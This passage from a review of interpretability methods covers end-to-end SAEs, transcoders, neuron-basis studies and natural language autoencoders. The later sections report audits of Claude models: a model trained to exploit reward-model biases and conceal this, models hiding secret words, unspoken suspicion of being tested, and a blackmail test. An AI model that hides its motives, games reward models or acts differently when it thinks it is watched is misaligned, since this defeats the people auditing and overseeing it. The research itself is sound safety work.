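Both of these designs still learn by reconstructing activations. Braun and colleagues replaced that goal. During training, they insert the SAE's output into the language model, run the remaining layers and compare the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$. The language model's weights stay fixed. The full version of their end-to-end loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2,$$

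where $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE. The first term measures the change in predictions. The last term penalises changes to later activations, which keeps the model closer to its usual internal route.

The table compares three SAEs at the same layer of GPT-2 small. All three started with 46,080 latents and damage the model's predictions by similar amounts.

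| Trained to match | L0 | Latents that fire | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the SAE's layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on the output and later activations needed about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE and 11,000 fewer latents overall. Its automated interpretability scores were no worse.

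Braun and colleagues also tested whether a wider ordinary SAE could match the end-to-end SAEs. Increasing the width to 76,800 latents made no noticeable difference, and neither did doubling the training data. This is the most direct evidence that changing the objective can do more than adding width. But the wider SAE was only 1.7 times as wide, while end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Wide dictionaries also need more data, so a fairer test would increase both together. Prediction loss is also nearly the quantity that the end-to-end SAEs were trained to minimise, so their advantage on that measure is unsurprising. Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so it makes sense to train for that.

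### Imitating a layer's computation

Transcoders learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so their latents describe what the block does. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear shortcut, which gives a skip transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the block's input. The shortcut handles whatever part of the computation is linear, leaving the rest to the latents.

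The team compared transcoders with SAEs that reconstruct the same MLP outputs, giving both the same width and 32 active latents. The detection test is a form of automated interpretability, and guessing would score 50%.

| Language model and width | Type | Detection score | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 | SAE | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| | Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
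| | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072 | SAE | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.53% |

Without the shortcut, the transcoder's latents were easier to describe than the SAE's, but the transcoder damaged predictions slightly more. Part of the skip transcoder's advantage therefore comes from the shortcut, a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues also found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, and they suggest combining transcoders with the Matryoshka loss.

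They recommend that researchers switch to transcoders, partly because SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn many of the same features. Dictionaries for neighbouring MLP blocks overlap much less, so the same training compute yields more distinct features.

None of these scores measures whether transcoder latents match the model's own units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this on a language model whose units they knew. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to fire on each token. Each block's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, and most of the neurons are easy to interpret.

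A transcoder matched the neurons' output directions more closely than an SAE when both had the correct width and number of active latents. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and that of its most similar latent was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other numbers of active latents and with the Matryoshka loss, and the SAE never scored above 0.469.

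This should have been an ideal case for the SAE, because the true directions would have reconstructed every output exactly. Its failure shows that the right width and sparsity don't guarantee the right latents. The test also suited the transcoder, which has nearly the same form as the block it was trained to reproduce. MLP blocks in ordinary language models have many more active neurons, so the gap between the SAE and the transcoder could be smaller there.

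### Keeping the latents that affect the output

Another approach is to train a dictionary, keep the latents that matter most to the model's predictions and train again around them. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start with a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has about 65,000 latents. They score each latent in its smallest nested dictionary by

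$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\big( \lvert z_j \; g \cdot \bar{d}_j \rvert \big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, $\bar{d}_j$ is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length one, and $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over sampled tokens. Like attribution patching, this estimates an effect without removing the latent.

They keep the smallest group of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. They copy the encoder directions of this group, called the core, into a new SAE and keep them fixed, while reinitializing everything else randomly. Every nested reconstruction includes the core. After training, they score the core and the smallest group of new latents together and choose the next core. After seven rounds, the last two cores shared 197 latents.

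New SAEs trained around these 197 latents kept using them. When the researchers substituted 197 random directions, the SAE almost stopped using the random directions during training, so the selection had found useful directions. At the same total width, the new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures. The clearest gains were in absorption and in editing one fact while leaving others alone. But automated interpretability fell sharply at the lowest L0 settings. The main version exempts the 197 core latents from the sparsity limit, which allows more active latents, although a version without the exemption showed similar trends.

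The scoring rule excludes rare latents. Any latent that fires on less than 1% of the sampled tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, however much it matters when it fires. The Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 would fail this test on similar text, because Arabic made up only 0.13% of their tokens. Distillation can therefore find a reliable set of common latents, but the remaining latents still have to cover everything else.

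### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

These methods would be easier to judge if researchers knew what a good dictionary for a task looked like. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) builds one from labelled examples. The task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Each sentence is described by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear.

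Each value of an attribute gets a vector, equal to the average activation on sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. For the recipient Mary, this is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average gives an approximation of any activation, which the team subjected to three tests:

- **Sufficiency:** They replace the activations of a group of attention heads with the approximation and check whether the model still prefers the right name.
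- **Necessity:** They remove the approximation, leaving only the average activation and the approximation error. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do no better than with the average alone.
- **Control:** They subtract the vector for one name and add the vector for another. The model's prediction should match the one it makes with the real activation from a sentence containing the new name.

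The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests (sufficiency, necessity and control), so it gives SAEs a realistic standard to meet. ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on sufficiency and necessity but poorly on control. TopK SAEs trained on the same sentences came close to the supervised dictionary on control. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse on all three tests, even though researchers normally use that kind of text.

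The control test also guards against a misleading benefit of width. A dictionary with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of the two names and their order, while a dictionary that kept these attributes separate would need only a few hundred. Swapping a single latent in the larger dictionary would produce the right prediction, but only by overwriting the whole description of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore limited edits to two latents and measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

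Researchers can use this standard only when they already know the relevant attributes. Makelov and colleagues, who call the choice of attributes crucial, took theirs from an earlier study of how GPT-2 small performs the task. Human intuition may be a poor substitute for such a study. Bolik and colleagues compared words by how many active latents they shared, and found almost no relation to people's judgements of how typical items are of categories such as birds. Supervised dictionaries can test whether an SAE separates known concepts, but they can't reveal unlabelled ones.

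### Why better training still needs width

Better training can free latents that would otherwise be lost to splitting, but a dictionary still cannot give more concepts their own latents than it has latents. If half of the 12 million working latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary were redundant, and better training moved them all to new concepts, coverage would at most double. Covering concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would require a roughly 83-fold increase.

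Training on effects can also discard information that matters later. An end-to-end SAE learns from the model's predictions on ordinary text, so a feature that affects behaviour only in rare situations has little influence on the loss, even though an auditor might be looking for such a feature. Ordinary reconstruction training puts some pressure on the SAE to represent information even when the model isn't using it. This wastes latents when the goal is to explain typical behaviour, but helps when nobody knows which behaviour to test.

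Bussmann, Paulo, Korznikov and Martin-Linares, with their colleagues, mainly compared dictionaries of equal width, so we can't tell from the gains they measured how much width better training could replace. When Bussmann and colleagues widened their Matryoshka SAEs, most scores improved or held steady. This suggests that better training makes extra width more useful, at least up to 65,000 latents, which is about one five-hundredth the width of Anthropic's widest dictionary.

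## Interpreting models without wide dictionaries

All of the designs described so far require someone to choose the number of latents. In 2026, several groups tried to interpret models without a dictionary. Some returned to the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. Others trained language models to describe activations in English, which can express a rare concept with a phrase instead of a latent.

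### The case against superposition in neurons

An MLP neuron in most recent language models computes two scores from its input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron then adds $h\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Since $h$ can be positive or negative, researchers often study a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately.

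In 2023, neurons looked like a poor unit to study. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports a blinded test on a one-layer model, in which a person rated learned latents as far more interpretable than neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The usual explanation was superposition, which would make a network pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

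Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence for this. In a well-known example from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car in a combination that later neurons would decode. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

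He also retrained InceptionV1 with standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but in the new version 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and large ones had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the division happens in the model itself.

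Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and 7% have two related ones. He hasn't yet understood the remaining 2% to 4%. Many apparent second functions are extensions of the first. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

These percentages depend on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Removing one famous example doesn't show that networks avoid superposition, and the toy networks of 2022 clearly used it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image model from 2012, whose neurons gave less complete and less interpretable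 explanations than its principal components. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's architecture is also old.

### How Goodfire tested neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

Goodfire tested sparsity by keeping only the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's router-chosen experts on each token and setting the others to zero. This removed 92.2% of the neuron activations and raised prediction loss by 2.9%. The 131,072-latent SAE that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used for one MLP block of Gemma 2 2B raised loss by 1.6%. The neurons do well on accuracy, since Goodfire's figure covers all layers at once, but the SAE used 32 latents per token, a tenth as many units.

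To find out what a neuron does, the team traced which earlier neurons make it fire and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. This test was easy because the other passages were random text, as in SAEBench. In a harder test, the team switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage the team considered repairable. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

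The descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where the team found most of the effect on later layers. The average rise in loss can be small even when the effect in unusual situations is large. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one reason to interpret models was to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen.

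Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline. Neurons beat that baseline, which shows that they are special directions, but not whether an SAE of any given width would score higher on the same tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAEs, found them equally sparse, and used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons, with no dictionary. Their result is the best evidence that SAEs may be unnecessary for circuit analysis, though being as sparse as some SAEs doesn't rule out an advantage for much wider ones.

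### How many neurons a large model needs

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model and excludes its shared expert, a block of neurons that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the required share to 12%.

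The same post covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai found how many neurons each model must keep per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table shows the dense families, in which every token passes through all the neurons.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
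| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model needs 286,000 neurons, an average of about 4,600 for each of its 62 layers. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the same family have an L0 between 10 and 150. These SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained, so they and the neurons aren't equally accurate, but someone explaining one token has far more neurons to consider than latents.

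This is consistent with the result on circuits, because explaining why a model gave one particular answer can require few neurons even if preserving all of its predictions requires hundreds of thousands.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the router has already grouped the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with k-means instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Goodfire's model may behave differently, because its router depends less on which token it is handling.

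### Judging neurons by what they write

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output makes the connection clear, because it promotes the name "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

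They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into words. It measures how a small change in an activation affects the output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, so some readings may be wrong.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

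The 1% figure supports Cammarata's view that neurons seldom mix concepts arbitrarily. It is less informative about monitoring, because a neuron can write one concept in several unrelated contexts. When the "John" neuron fires, someone watching for hacking can't tell from that neuron alone whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

In practical tests, neurons used without a dictionary or labels performed much as SAEs have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to activations steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned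 models.

### Whether superposition requires a learned dictionary

Part of this dispute comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can respond to several things without superposition. For instance, a model could store 100 features in 100 perpendicular directions that don't line up with its 100 neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mixture of features, even though the model had room for all of them. So polysemantic neurons aren't conclusive evidence for superposition.

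Neurons that each represent one concept aren't conclusive evidence against superposition. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If each neuron writes one concept and most of those concepts differ, there is still superposition in the residual stream, where most SAEs are trained, because it has to carry more concepts than it has dimensions.

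The neuron studies therefore support skipping the dictionary more strongly for MLP blocks than for the residual stream. In an MLP block, a researcher can record each neuron's output before the outputs are added together. But the residual stream also contains the outputs of attention heads, which have no such neurons.

Neurons also solve only part of the coverage problem that motivated wide dictionaries. They account for an MLP block's output with no reconstruction error, but Gemma 3 27B has only about 1.3 million neurons across all its layers, while Anthropic's widest dictionary has about 12 million working latents for a single layer. If no single neuron represents a particular London borough, the model has to represent it with a combination of neurons, which researchers still have to identify.

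### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, keep the idea of reconstruction but replace the dictionary with English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

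$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(t) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(t)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This objective doesn't require readable text. The two copies could in principle invent a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

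NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after the initial training on summaries, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. The models and layers differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method reconstructs activations better, but English descriptions can evidently explain about as much of the variance as millions of latents do.

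### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. In one prompt, they mentioned it even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. The auditors guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

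In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To check, the team used attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE latents affect an answer. The graphs showed a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92.

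NLA descriptions also suggest that Opus 4.6 often suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary user conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. They treat the rates as useful only for comparisons. The rates moved in the expected direction when the team made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from suspicion.

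The most direct comparison with SAEs comes from an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover this motive. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that linked these habits.

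The team trained only one SAE for this comparison, so we can't tell from the result whether a wider one would have found the missing concept. There is some reason to doubt it, because the SAE was trained only on generic text, where the concept was presumably rare, and even a wide dictionary needs examples of a concept to learn a latent for it. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and already contained information about the biases. This is an advantage of the method, but it means the two tools started with different information.

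NLAs can also help when the model changes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest. For most models trained to conceal a secret word, they uncovered the word by describing how the model's activations differed from those of the original model.

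### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and that statements that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

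Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal allows false descriptions, because a description only has to contain enough information to identify the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "a letter to a bank" for every poem about the sea, the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the right activation, and the pair would score well. Starting from accurate summaries makes such an extreme case unlikely, but the score wouldn't reveal it. An infinitely wide SAE has a similar weakness.

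Checking a description against the text catches false claims about the text but not about what the model is thinking. Šekrst and Geld point out that tests of evaluation awareness show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. That could be a belief about being tested, or only a reaction to artificial wording or benchmark formatting.

Interventions can show that a description contains information the model uses, though not that every statement in it is true. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

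Descriptions can also leave things out. In one blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote explicitly that it suspected a test, but descriptions of the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. In the auditing game, NLAs trained at a later layer named specific biases without mentioning reward models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) treats omissions and invented details as general problems of such methods, and improves its own descriptions with further training on preferred answers.

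With NLAs, coverage therefore no longer depends on dictionary width, but an auditor is left with much the same uncertainty as when no deception latent fires in a dictionary. The verbalizer may leave out deception that is present, and its descriptions may also be wrong when they mention deception.

### What dictionaries still offer

SAEs take much less compute to run than NLAs. An SAE needs one encoder pass per activation, while an NLA has to generate about 500 tokens, or 5 million for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. For Gemma 3 27B, the NLA's reinforcement learning alone took 36 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. A very wide SAE also takes a lot of compute to train, but anyone can then apply it to large amounts of text.

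A trained SAE also produces the same latents every time it is run on the same activation. Researchers can count how often a latent fires in a million conversations, compare the count before and after further training, and remove the latent to measure its effect. An NLA samples its wording, so two runs on one activation can produce different descriptions. Counting a concept also requires another model to judge whether each description mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put considerable effort into designing such a judge for evaluation awareness, and it agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions.

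Neurons are as easy to count as SAE latents and need no extra training. But SAEs can be applied to the residual stream, which includes the output of attention heads, and they describe each token with far fewer active units. SAE latents are less fixed than neurons, because training the SAE again may produce a different set.

Researchers can also use SAEs to check the newer methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE latents generally supported NLA descriptions, although the descriptions were often more specific. An SAE doesn't generate text, so it can't invent claims as an NLA can. Its latents may have misleading labels, but a researcher can check a label against the text that activates the latent.

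The choice also depends on how complete an account of the model people want. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Catching such misbehaviour during training or everyday use means reading very many activations, which suits a tool that has fixed units and needs little compute better than one that writes a paragraph about each activation.
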